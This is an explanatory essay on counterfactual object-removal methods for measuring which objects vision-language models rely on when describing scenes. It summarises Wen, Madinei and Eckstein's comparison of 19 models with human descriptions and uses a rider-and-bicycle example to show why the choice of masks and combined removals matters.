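Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Perception*, used generated backgrounds to compare vision-language models with people. Their method, Counterfactual Semantic Saliency, measures how much the description of a scene changes when an object disappears. It has four steps:

1. GPT-4o lists the objects in a photograph, leaving out background such as sky and ground.
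2. A segmentation program, SAM 3, outlines each object. The researchers merge outlines with the same label if they are less than 30 pixels apart, and discard any that cover more than 30 per cent of the image.
3. An image generator, Nano Banana 2, removes one object at a time. Human annotators checked that the objects had gone.
4. The model describes the original and the edited image five times each, in one sentence that says what might be happening.

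A separate program converts each description into a vector that represents its meaning. The object's score is 1 minus the average cosine similarity over all 25 pairs of descriptions between the two sets. If the average similarity is 0.95 after removing a cup and 0.70 after removing a fishing rod, the cup scores 0.05 and the rod 0.30. A removal that changed nothing would still score above zero, because a model's descriptions of the same image vary. This matters little when ranking objects within one scene.

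The researchers tested 19 models on 307 scenes with three to six removable objects each, which gave 1,306 edited images. They also collected descriptions from 227 people. About ten people described each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same scene.

The critical object in a scene was the one whose removal changed people's descriptions the most. The models identified it in 57 to 65 per cent of scenes, compared with about 25 per cent for guessing. Descriptions from one group of people identified the same critical object as another group's in 73 per cent of scenes. In the quarter of scenes where people agreed least, the models did no worse than people. But in the quarter with the second-highest agreement, people matched the critical object in 99 per cent of scenes, while the models averaged 74 per cent.

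Size seems to explain part of the gap. Removing a large object changed the models' descriptions more, relative to other objects, than it changed people's. The models were also more sensitive to central or visually striking objects, and less sensitive to people in the scene. In one photograph, removing a fishing rod changed human descriptions from fishing equipment to rubbish, but none of the 19 models ranked the rod first. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a much larger white bird.

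Models that were more oversensitive to size tended to be worse at identifying the critical object, with a correlation of −0.61. The correlations for the other three factors were not statistically significant. The sample included only 19 models, several from the same families, so the correlation doesn't establish that size causes the gap.

The results don't seem to depend on one generator. The gap remained when an older program with a different design removed the objects, and when two other programs compared the sentences.

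Wen and colleagues also compared removal with maps for one model, Qwen3-VL-4B. They scored each object by the highest value inside its outline on any of the maps for the words of the description. They then compared the ranking by this score with the ranking from removal, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The average was −0.34 for raw attention, −0.30 for Grad-CAM and −0.24 for AGCAM. They describe the maps as often too cluttered or too sparse to interpret, but that would explain a correlation near zero better than a negative one. Taking the highest value over all words is also a crude way to combine maps, so the result may not apply to carefully selected attention heads.

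Salient-object detectors are networks trained to outline the objects that people find most noticeable. The researchers tested two. U²-Net found the critical object in 48 per cent of scenes, and the Visual Saliency Transformer found it in 41 per cent. Both did better than guessing but worse than the weakest vision-language model, which found it in 57 per cent. So an object's visual prominence is only a rough guide to its importance in describing the scene.

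A low removal score doesn't prove that a model ignored the object in the original photograph. Wen and colleagues found that models could often infer a removed object from the rest of the scene, and sometimes described it as if it were still there. For example, a model might have used a fishing rod in the original photograph, then relied on a tackle box after the rod was removed.

### The rider and the bicycle

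Removing an object can confirm that an output depends on something inside a mask, but somebody has to choose the mask first. Wen and colleagues instruct GPT-4o to treat "man with umbrella" as two objects, the man with his umbrella and the umbrella by itself. Their rule for merging outlines turns a group of candles into one object, so the experiment can't show that a description depends on a single candle. These choices are sensible, but they are made before the experiment begins, so the experiment can't settle the philosophical question of what to treat as one object.

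FIDO avoids some of this by searching for its own region, but its preference for small regions favours parts over whole objects.

Suppose a model gives the label "cycling" a score of 0.90 for a photograph of a woman riding a bicycle. An experimenter treats the cyclist as one object, removes her and the bicycle together, and finds that the score falls to 0.10. The output clearly depends on something in that area, but removing the rider and the bicycle separately could give very different results:

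| What the model needs | Rider removed | Bicycle removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rider | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| The bicycle | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both together | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Either one | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Neither, only the painted cycle lane | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Removing the rider and the bicycle together separates only the model that relies on the cycle lane from the other four. Removing each one separately identifies a model that needs the rider, the bicycle or both. But it can't distinguish a model that accepts either one from a model that uses neither, because the model that accepts either can still use the object that remains. All three removals are needed to tell the five models apart, and their scores, together with the original score, also give the interaction value for the pair.

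If the model needs both, it might need a person riding a bicycle, or just a person and a bicycle somewhere in the picture. The experimenter could test this by moving the woman to the pavement and leaving the bicycle on the road. If the score stays at 0.90, the model doesn't need her to be riding. If it falls, the arrangement probably matters, provided that the edited picture looks natural. The model might also use the wheels and not the rest of the bicycle. Removing only the wheels, and then only the frame, would help to settle that.

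After removing the rider, the generator has to fill in the part of the bicycle that her leg hid, and show the bicycle standing, leaning or lying on the ground. It also has to keep or erase her shadow. In one of Wen and colleagues' scenes, removing a television with a pink light also removed the light's glow from the wall. If the rider's shadow stays on the road, it might be enough for the model to keep the same label, and the experimenter might conclude that the model hadn't used the rider at all.

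The number of possible removals grows quickly in busier scenes. Six objects can be removed in 63 combinations, and Wen and colleagues tested only the six that remove a single object. In a photograph of a race with six well-separated riders, removing any one rider might hardly change the description, so all six could get low scores even if the description was entirely about the riders. Removing all six together would show that the description depends on them, but the experimenter would have to think to treat them as a group.
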